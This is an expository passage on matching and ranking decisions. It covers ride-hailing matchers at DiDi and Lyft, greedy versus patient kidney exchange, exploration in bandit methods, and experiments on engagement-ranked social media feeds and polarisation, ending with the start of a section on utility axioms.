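*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a similar method at the ride-hailing company DiDi. For two weeks in five cities, the test alternated every three hours between this method and an existing matcher that did not account for future effects. Drivers' total income was 1.34% higher on average under the new method. The existing matcher was a strong baseline because DiDi had tuned many of its business rules to suit it.

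Individual cities differed from the average. Income rose by 1.98% and 1.26% in the two largest and by 0.28% in a medium-sized one. In the two smallest it changed by +0.15% and −0.74%, and the share of requests that ended in a completed trip fell by about 1%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that riders and drivers are so sparse in small cities that a short-sighted method already does well. A 1% gain may be worth a lot to a large company but might not cover a small company's engineering costs.

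In *GenMatch*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed DiDi's logs from three cities and found that the 2022 method had a completion rate 0.5% to 0.7% lower than the standard matcher DiDi was using by 2026. They also replaced the assignment solver in that matcher with a greedy one. The greedy solver looked better on pickup times alone, because pickups became 0.2% to 0.3% shorter, but the completion rate fell by 1.3% to 2.4%.

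Their own model, GenMatch, raised the completion rate by 3.86% in live tests in three cities. It focuses on the current batch and uses future value as one of several inputs. It learns from past trips which offers drivers accept and which rides people cancel, then builds the set of matches one pair at a time, rescoring the remaining pairs after each choice. When Liu and colleagues froze the scores at the start and gave them to an exact solver, the completion rate fell by 3.1% in one city's replay. The comparison is biased towards GenMatch because its scores are meant for step-by-step use. Still, it shows that a greedy procedure that updates its scores after each choice can beat an exact solver that uses fixed ones.

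### Optimal at each moment, worse over 25 minutes

Drivers can refuse a ride, so Lyft has studied offering each ride to several drivers at once. This raises the chance that somebody accepts quickly, but a driver with an offer pending can't receive another. In *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) simulated the change using 25 minutes of data from a US city on a weekday afternoon, with a new round of offers every three seconds.

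One method found the best set of offers in each round. Another used an approximation that, in its basic form, guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the best score for the round. Over the whole 25 minutes, the exact method often did worse than the approximation. Ekbatani and colleagues explain that the exact method used up the best drivers as early as it could, which left fewer good ones for later riders.

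This is a good reason not to judge a matcher by its score on a single round. It doesn't show that approximate methods are better in general, since this one didn't plan ahead and its errors happened to leave useful drivers free. When the simulation held drivers back on purpose, by requiring a larger gain before adding one to an offer, matches became slower and fewer under every method in that comparison.

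The simulation scored matches by distance alone and assumed that drivers would keep accepting offers at the same rate. In practice, drivers might accept fewer offers after accepting rides that then went to somebody else. Ekbatani and colleagues estimate that if acceptance rates fell by about 40%, most of the benefit of multiple offers would be lost. A score for a single round cannot include that loss, because it appears only when drivers change their behaviour.

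They also compared giving the ride to the first driver who accepts with waiting for the other replies and choosing the best. Waiting improved the average match score in all 56 configurations, by about 0.007 on scores of around 0.65. It also added about a second to each match and led to fewer matches in 54 configurations. The average loss was 0.6 of a match in runs of roughly 260, so the choice matters little unless a missed match has serious consequences.

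### Kidney exchange: match now or wait

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible with them. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap donors. A patient who misses a match may die. An organiser can match each new pair as soon as a compatible pair is available, or wait for the pool to grow. Matching immediately is greedy, and it may use up the only compatible partner for a pair that arrives next week.

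Akbarpour, Li and Oveis Gharan (2014), in *Dynamic Matching Market Design*, argue for waiting before matching people. They compare greedy matching with a *patient* rule that matches people only when they are about to leave. In their model, any two participants have the same small chance of being compatible. In their example, that chance is 1 in 50, and 1,000 participants arrive in each period and stay for one period on average. Over 1,000 periods, greedy matching leaves at least 23,800 people unmatched, while the patient rule leaves at most 23.

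A rough calculation shows why the gap is so large. Under greedy matching, no two people in the pool are compatible, because they would already have matched. The pool stays at about 33 people, and anyone who runs out of time leaves unmatched. Under the patient rule, the pool holds about 500 people. Someone about to leave has a 1 in 50 chance of being compatible with each of the others, so the probability that nobody is compatible is about 0.98^500, or 1 in 24,000.

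The patient rule works only if the organiser knows who is about to leave. Akbarpour and colleagues find that greedy matching is close to the best possible when the organiser lacks that knowledge. Participants may also exaggerate their urgency to get a match sooner. The paper presents a mechanism under which telling the truth is close to optimal in large markets, provided participants are not too impatient.

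Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack (2018), in *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets*, reach a different conclusion by dividing pairs into two types. Easy-to-match pairs may be compatible with either type. Hard-to-match pairs are compatible only with easy ones, and they are the majority, largely because of blood types. In a large market, many hard-to-match pairs are always waiting, so almost every easy pair finds a partner on arrival. The number of matches therefore depends on how many easy pairs arrive. Waiting does not bring in more easy pairs, and some leave before they are matched. With monthly matching, about 4% of easy pairs leave this way if pairs stay for a year on average.

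Ashlagi and colleagues then ran simulations with data on 1,364 pairs from the National Kidney Registry, a US exchange. On average, one pair arrived per day, and unmatched pairs left after 360 days.

| Rule | Pairs matched | Average wait (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.1% | 204 |
| Patient | 43.9% | 279 |
| Monthly batches | 41.5% | 209 |

At this arrival rate, the patient rule matches about three more pairs a year than greedy matching, but the average wait is 75 days longer, and many patients spend that time on dialysis. Monthly batches match fewer pairs than greedy matching and have a longer average wait.

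The two papers disagree partly because one model has a single type of participant and the other has two. They also treat market growth differently. Akbarpour and colleagues assume that the chance that two people are compatible falls as the market grows, so each person has about the same number of possible partners whatever the market's size. Ashlagi and colleagues keep that chance fixed, so everyone has more possible partners in a larger market.

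The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. In the first model, greedy matching leaves 23,800 people unmatched and the patient rule leaves 23, a difference of about 1,000 times. The share of people matched differs much less: no more than 97.6% under greedy matching and about 99.998% under the patient rule.

The evidence from kidney exchange favours the model with two types. Of 4,132 pairs in three US exchanges, only about 8% had no compatible partner, yet no set of swaps could match more than about 60% of all the pairs. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that under a model with a single type, few pairs in a large pool go unmatched if nearly all of them have a compatible partner.

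The result may differ for other organs. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) finds in simulations that allocating hearts from up to five donors together can significantly increase the years of life gained. One likely reason is that some patients gain more from a given heart than others, so a wider choice allows better matches. Ashlagi and colleagues counted matches without considering their quality. Batching also requires donors who remain stable during the wait, but after a death from circulatory failure, doctors must allocate the heart without delay.

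### When greedy choice stops a system learning

A choice can also limit what a system learns. Suppose a clinic can send two kinds of appointment reminder. Reminder A works 60% of the time and reminder B 50%, but the clinic doesn't know this. It tries each one once, then always sends the one with the better record. If A fails on its first trial and B succeeds, the clinic never sends A again, because A's average stays at zero and B's stays above zero. Over 1,000 patients, about 100 fewer appointments are kept than if the clinic had always sent A.

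This unlucky start has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or one in five. More data doesn't correct the mistake, because all of it is about B. A feed has the same problem with a new video that it never shows to anyone.

The solution is to use some choices for *exploration*, which means trying options to learn about them, instead of always *exploiting* the one that looks best so far. The simplest method, *epsilon-greedy*, picks an option at random in a small share of rounds, ε, and the current favourite in the rest. If ε is 0.1, about 100 of the 1,000 patients get a random reminder, and about 50 of those get B. Once A has regained the lead, exploring at this rate loses about 5 appointments per 1,000 patients. A fixed ε keeps causing this loss, so designers often reduce it over time.

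*Upper confidence bounds* encourage a system to explore options with few trials by adding a bonus to each option's average and picking the highest total. A common bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of trials and *n* is the number for that option. Suppose A has failed once and B has succeeded in two of three trials. A's total is 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 and B's is 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63, so the clinic sends A again. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues used a version of this method at DiDi to set the minimum probability of going ahead that a trip needs before the matcher will consider it.

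*Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over how good each option is. It draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the higher value. If the clinic starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then after A's failure and B's success, A still has a one in six chance of being picked next. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the clinic picks the worse option less often.

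Exploration can be hard to justify in medicine, where it means giving some patients a treatment that looks worse. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Hamsa Bastani, Mohsen Bayati and Khashayar Khosravi, 2021) proves that a greedy system does not always need to explore. Suppose the clinic estimates how well each reminder works for patients of different ages and habits. If patients vary enough, some will look better suited to A and others to B, whatever the current estimates are. The greedy rule then keeps choosing both, so its estimates improve without deliberate exploration.

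They prove that under this condition, with two options whose results depend linearly on patients' characteristics, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, which is the best possible rate. The condition fails if an option can look worse for everyone, as A did when the clinic treated all patients alike. They propose that a designer who can't be sure the condition holds start greedily and explore only if the data show that the estimates are not improving as they should.

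### When planning ahead is worth the cost

Planning ahead is worthwhile if the expected later saving is greater than what the system gives up now, after allowing for wrong forecasts. In the Lyft example with two riders, the system could send Driver A to Rider 1 at 6:00 and keep Driver B free. This loses one minute if nobody else requests a car and saves four if Rider 2 does. If the probability of the second request is *q*, keeping B free is worthwhile when 4*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/5. The system could also hold Rider 1's request until 6:01 and then decide. That loses one minute if nobody else requests a car and saves three if Rider 2 does, so it is worthwhile only when *q* > 1/4.

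A forecast can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. Suppose the system estimates a 40% chance of a second request and keeps B free. That choice saves half a minute on average if the true chance is 30%, but loses half a minute if it is 10%. The designer therefore needs to know how often errors put the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold, which average accuracy doesn't show.

A team can make the same comparison with its own logs. It should first calculate the greedy rule's regret, which is how much more perfect foresight would have gained. If that is less than a planner would cost to build and run, the team can stop there. Otherwise, it can replay the log with a planner that sees only the forecasts available at the time.

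The replay should include a very simple rule as well as the current system. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a producer who chooses how much to make in each of 500 periods. Two methods that learned to plan ahead did worse on average than a rule that always made the same amount. Knowing how the market worked mattered far more than the ability to plan. Tabular Q-learning, one of the two planning methods, had a regret of 800 to 1,000 units, while a method that started with the correct form of the demand curve, and had to estimate only two numbers in it, had a regret of about 5.

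If forecasts improve as data comes in, the planner can gradually rely on them more. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues used simulations to choose how much weight DiDi's matcher should give to future value. The best weight rose from 0.57 at the start of the day to 0.99 at the end in one city, and from 0.24 to 0.81 in another. They explain that early in the day the system has learned little about the value of each location, so it does better to rely mainly on fares.

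When the choice is between acting now and waiting, the team also needs to predict when people will leave. Zhou, Zhu and Shen (2026), in *A Learning-Based Hybrid Decision Framework for Matching Systems with User Departure Detection*, point out that this requires knowing how lengths of stay are distributed, not just their average. Matching at once tends to do better when a large share of people stay for a long time, while waiting does better when most leave quickly and a few very long stays raise the average. Their system estimates the distribution from recent departures, then chooses between the two rules for the next period. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) reports a study that found matching at once preferable when accurate predictions are unavailable.

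If the replay shows a gain, the next step is a switchback test with periods longer than the effects take to appear. That took hours at Lyft. In a kidney exchange, where pairs wait for months, a similar test could take years. Organisers may therefore have to rely on simulations and keep checking their assumptions about departures against what patients do.

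## Checking what happens when a feed is ranked by engagement

Social media companies can't tell directly whether someone was glad to have read a post, so they usually rank posts by engagement, which they can record. Researchers have checked the results by comparing these feeds with simpler ones, asking people about the posts they saw, and reordering the feeds of thousands of users.

### How a feed scores a post

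The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, draws on posts from accounts a user follows and from the rest of the site. xAI's *X algorithm* explains that a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking a post or replying to it. The final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. If *P*(*a*) is the predicted probability of action *a* and *w*ₐ is its weight, the score is

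Σ *w*ₐ *P*(*a*)

and posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed.

Twitter used the same kind of formula in code it released in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered counted 75 times as much as a retweet. With only these three terms and invented probabilities, two posts might score as follows.

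| Predicted action | Weight | Holiday photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| **Score** | | **0.0975** | **0.18** |

The insult ranks higher, although the photo is more than twice as likely to get a like. Of the insult's 0.18 points, 0.15 come from the small chance of an exchange with its author. A team can find out what a score mainly rewards by multiplying each action's weight by its typical probability.

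The weights alone can be misleading because they multiply predicted probabilities, so rare actions such as reports need large weights to affect the score much. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about X's more recent code, discusses a popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. People got this figure by dividing the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5. But if a user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the penalty is only 0.0234. A 4.7 percentage point increase in the chance of a like would offset that.

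A ranking formula with many terms can still serve a single goal. In April 2023, Twitter's formula covered ten types of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). All ten record what people do on the site, so none would measure the benefit if somebody read a post, learned something useful and closed the app. Subtracting points for reports removes some of the worst posts, but few people report a post just because they regret reading it.

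One quick check is whether any term in the ranking formula could rise while people used the site less. If none could, the formula measures only engagement, and adding another type of click won't make it balance engagement against anything else.

### Changing the metric at YouTube and Facebook

At first, YouTube recommended videos based largely on clicks. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering there, explained in a 2021 blog post that people often clicked on a video and then didn't watch it, so YouTube added watch time in 2012. But people can also watch something for a long time without valuing it. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only if the video got four or five stars. Most viewers don't answer these surveys, so the company trained a model to predict the ratings they would have given.

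The surveys can lower the score of a video that people watch to the end and then regret. But a predicted rating is still a proxy, and viewers rate single videos, not the whole evening. Someone might give five stars to each of twelve videos and still wish they had stopped after the third.

Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018 to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook denied that a ranking change was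 the source of the world's divisions.

Facebook had replaced one kind of engagement with another, and a quarrel can produce as many comments as a conversation. Jeff Allen, quoted by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, pointed out that Twitter's 2023 formula put a very similar emphasis on replies.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

You can't tell from published code what a formula does to people's feeds, because that also depends on the users and on what others post. For example, Twitter's code boosted paying subscribers, but the Knight First Amendment Institute says this might have less than doubled their reach or more than quadrupled it, and only Twitter could know.

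To measure the effect of engagement ranking directly, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. The researchers pre-registered the audit, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't choose the most striking comparisons afterwards.

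The differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings usually vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD means the average tweet in the engagement feed is angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed.

| What users rated | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
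| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, anger increased by 0.75 SD. Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the engagement feed, which were all four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make readers happier and less angry, since a pleasant feed should bring people back.

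The last two rows are the most useful for judging the metric. People slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed kept people on the site longer. A team that looked only at time spent and average satisfaction would have seen both improve and missed that people liked the political tweets less.

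The comparison feed contained only accounts that people had chosen to follow, so those choices can't fully explain the extra hostility. The audit still has limits. It compared the two feeds at one moment and asked people to consider every tweet, though they would normally scroll past many. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap across a wider range of values. They surveyed 715 X users about 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. People often reply to a post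 because it annoys them, and the formula counts the reply in the post's favour.

### Ranking by what people say they want

If engagement is a poor guide to what people want, a designer could ask them directly. Milli and colleagues tried this on the tweets they had already collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see others like it. They then kept the ten highest-scoring of each user's roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random.

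The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier. But it did this largely by removing tweets from the other side of politics. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers felt no better about the other side than they did with the engagement feed.

A small change avoided much of this. If someone says yes to fourteen tweets and the feed has room for ten, the original method drops four at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group, hostile tweets became much less common and the feed no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. Because the change affected only ties, it added a second objective without overriding anyone's stated preference.

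The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and about half the tweets in the pool had been selected for their engagement scores. A platform could choose from far more posts, including polite ones from the other side that rarely appeared in the sample.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) found no such narrowing among young adults. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them more.

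Twenty participants then built a feed from fifteen posts for a fictional user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Compared with a feed ranked by engagement, their feeds contained more trustworthy sources near the top and a similar mix of political views. Their feeds resembled the engagement-ranked one less than randomly chosen feeds did.

This is weak evidence that asking people avoids the political side effect. The researchers deliberately included a range of views in the fifteen posts, and participants were choosing for somebody else. People may find it easier to recommend opposing views to a stranger than to accept them in their own feeds. Kim and colleagues also excluded four people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they clicked on, so the study can't show how common the gap is. Milli and colleagues had a much larger sample and asked people about tweets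 from their own feeds.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people reordered their own feeds according to values they chose. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking, so a designer who switches from one to the other should expect a very different feed, though not a reversed one.

### Reordering the feeds of real users

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people use a different feed, which asking them about tweets can't show. Their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, involved 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US election campaign and appeared in *Science* the following year. It examined *affective polarisation*, meaning hostility towards people who support another party.

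A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other party. Posts expressing at least four counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week either moving hostile posts far down or adding more of them. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

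People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for the first group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. Still, the two changes to the feed shifted feelings in opposite directions, as we would expect if hostile posts were the cause. The changes also affected anger and sadness while people were using the feed, but not in a survey after the experiment.

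Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares when people saw fewer hostile posts. However, these people reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A fall of more than a third would matter to a company, but the experiment was too small to tell whether it was real or due to chance.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and longer experiment. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they assigned 9,386 people to either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Three of the alternatives came from an open competition among researchers.

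Several used *bridging-based ranking*, which favours posts that could appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Suppose one post has a 90% chance of interesting a Democrat and a 10% chance of interesting a Republican, while another has a 45% chance with each. The first has the higher average, 50% against 45%. A simple bridging rule that scores each post by the lower of its two chances would choose the second, by 45% to 10%. Other versions favour posts whose text shows qualities such as compassion or curiosity.

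| Feed | What it changed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of either party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
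| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

On average, the five feeds reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term increase of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that increase. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement.

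Average daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. If X's ranking had already maximised time on the site, a change made for other reasons should not have increased it. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms are not on the Pareto front between what is good for business and what is good for society, so they could improve both at once. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so it is unclear whether people spent more time on X overall or moved some of it from their phones.

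People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. Most of this effect came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. One possible reason is that news is unpleasant to read. Another is that these feeds replaced some political posts with ones from accounts people didn't follow, which may have removed posts they valued. The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy between groups or support for political violence.

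The result for polarisation is less secure than its sample size suggests. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If none of the feeds had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold would be about 40%. Polarisation was lower with all five feeds, but they shared a control group, so all five would have looked better if that group had become slightly more polarised by chance. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation.

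The evidence for bridging is also limited. Neither Uprank Bridging alone nor Diverse Approval had a significant effect, and Diverse Approval reduced the time people spent on X. The bridging feed that did have a significant effect also moved insults and outrage down the feed. The experiment didn't show reliable differences between the five feeds, so a designer can't conclude from it that Add News is the best or that bridging fails.

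### Limiting the most extreme users on Bluesky

A browser extension alters a feed the platform has already ranked, but the social network Bluesky lets outsiders build whole feeds. William Brady and colleagues built three and assigned them at random to 2,000 users for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

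Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share differently. After the election, users of the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

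Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) suggests how a feed can fill with posts that few of its readers respond to. Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic posts. Most activity around such posts comes from small groups, and an engagement formula can use their reactions to predict that everyone else will be interested. A designer can check for this by measuring what share of a post's engagement comes from the most active 1% of users.

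The university's two accounts disagree on how the third feed worked. According to Northwestern University, it gave less prominence to people who posted a great deal and also made toxic posts less likely to appear. According to Kellogg Insight, it only reduced the influence of extreme users and did not judge content. The difference matters because a feed that filters out toxic posts will naturally contain fewer of them. If limiting a few accounts has the same effect, a platform could reduce toxicity without defining it. Bluesky's users lean left, so the same feed might have different effects elsewhere.

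### Why the Meta election studies found no effect

Researchers working with Meta ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In separate experiments, they gave some people a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, showed less from politically like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. The changes altered what people saw but did not measurably change polarisation or other political attitudes.

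Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest one explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, which is that most people in such experiments have used a ranked feed for years, and turning it off may not undo its earlier effects. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks, including some who had already chosen the chronological feed.

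When those people switched to the ranked feed, their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People who turned the ranking off showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led some users to follow conservative activists, and people kept following such accounts after turning the ranking off. A study that only turns ranking off could therefore miss the effect of turning it on.

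This helps to explain the null results on political opinions, but not those on polarisation, because Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation even when they turned ranking on. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests a better explanation, that the Meta experiments tested different changes. A chronological feed can still contain many hostile posts, and showing people more from the other party may include its angriest members. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of hostile content directly. The platforms and years also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

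The null results are a reason to interpret the Twitter audit cautiously. People felt worse about the other side immediately after reading a tweet, but such feelings may not last. A team that surveys users only while they are scrolling could mistake a brief reaction for a lasting change.

### The case for engagement ranking

Companies argue that people are worse off without ranking. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued this at a press briefing in Australia in September 2026, when the country was considering a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. He said that engagement can fall by as much as half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. He also said that chronological feeds fill up with posts from companies, brands and publishers, and that people miss more of the posts they want (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement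 falls by half without the algorithm*).

Constantin replies that lower engagement is what the law's supporters want, so it can't count as a warning. That is a fair point about time spent, but it doesn't answer the claim about satisfaction. If people spend less time on Instagram and also like it less, a legislator should take their lower satisfaction seriously. Mosseri's reported remarks include no figure for the drop, so outsiders can't judge its size.

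Independent studies support part of the defence. In the Meta experiments, people used Facebook and Instagram less with a chronological feed. On Twitter, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement formula chose, by 0.06 standard deviations. On X, however, seven weeks without ranking had no significant effect on engagement or well-being. About 79% of those who switched to the chronological feed used X at least as much as before, compared with about 81% of those who kept the ranked one. A chronological feed may work better on a site for news and argument than on one where people want to see photos from their friends.

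A company can also point out that designers don't always know what will improve users' experience. Add News gave people credible reporting, which many say they want, but it made their reported experience worse. Survey data is also scarcer than click data, because platforms record almost everything a user clicks but rarely know what the user thinks of a particular post.

Even if engagement ranking is better than no ranking, another way of ranking may be better still. The feeds tested by Stray and colleagues and by Piccardi and colleagues kept the platform's personalised selection and changed only part of it. On Bluesky, people enjoyed a different ranking more than the engagement feed. A company that defends its formula should compare it with alternatives like these, measuring satisfaction as well as time spent, and report results for political posts separately.

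### How ranking changes what people post

All these experiments changed feeds for only a small share of readers. Creators still wrote for everyone else, so their incentives stayed the same. Suppose an angry post earns a politician 10,000 extra views among a million followers. If an experiment reorders the feeds of 500 typical followers, the politician loses about five of those views and has no reason to write differently. If the platform changed everyone's feed, the politician could lose all 10,000.

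Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how ranking changes what people post. Creators learn which messages ranking rewards, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. An experiment could then find that ranking has little effect on readers' beliefs even if ranking has made public debate worse. The article is a commentary and doesn't measure the size of this effect. Polish parties' comments to Facebook after 2018 suggest that it can be substantial, although parties have an obvious interest in blaming the platform for their own negative campaigns.

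The same process makes a chronological feed a poor guide to what people would see if feeds had never been ranked. If creators have already learned to post angry material, it will appear in the chronological feed too. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison may therefore understate the long-term effect of ranking. Constantin makes a similar point about Instagram, arguing that brands post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. Turning ranking off lets their posts flood the feed, at least until they adjust.

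Stray and colleagues expect the benefits of their feeds to grow if a platform adopts them for everyone. Creators would have a reason to post more constructive material, and users who became less polarised would share fewer polarising posts. The changes would also reach people's phones. These expectations are reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test them.

Creators might also learn to satisfy the new formula without becoming more constructive. A model that rewards signs of compassion or curiosity can give a high score to a post that opens with "I'm genuinely curious" and then insults much of the country. This would be adversarial Goodhart again, and an experiment on readers wouldn't reveal it, because creators wouldn't yet have had a reason to game the formula.

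Bluesky users can already choose MySky, a feed that ranks posts by whether they are constructive as well as by how much engagement they are likely to get. Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) reports in *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, the feed's settings show users the whole ranking process. Because these users chose the feed, its popularity doesn't show how other people would react to it, and 60,000 readers are probably too few to change what politicians and journalists write. To measure whether ranking changes what creators post, a platform would have to change the ranking for most of a creator's audience, wait long enough for the creator to notice, and compare their posts from before and after.

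## Deciding whether one score can stand for several objectives

The feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge made people slightly less polarised and their experience slightly worse. A platform choosing between such a feed and its old one has to decide how much of one benefit to give up for the other. It can decide in advance by combining both measures into a single score (*scalarisation*), or keep them separate and decide later. Researchers disagree about which is better, partly because they disagree about what a single score can represent.

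### The case for a single score

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single score, called utility. The preferences cover gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. A ≽ B means that someone likes A at least as much as B, and *p*A + (1 − *p*)C is a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

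- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both if the person is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for any C and any *p* above 0 and below 1. Mixing both options with the same third one doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some probability *p* makes the gamble *p*A + (1 − *p*)C exactly as good as B.

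The proof uses continuity to build the score. Suppose the best result of a taxi ride is arriving safely on time, which scores 1, and the worst is a fatal crash, which scores 0. If a passenger is indifferent between arriving ten minutes late and taking a one-in-a-million risk of the crash to arrive on time, then arriving late scores 0.999999. People accept small risks of death whenever they take a taxi instead of staying at home. If they refused any such risk to save time, continuity would fail.

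Doubling every score would not change any of the passenger's choices. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that a score of 7 means nothing until someone specifies the preferences it stands for.

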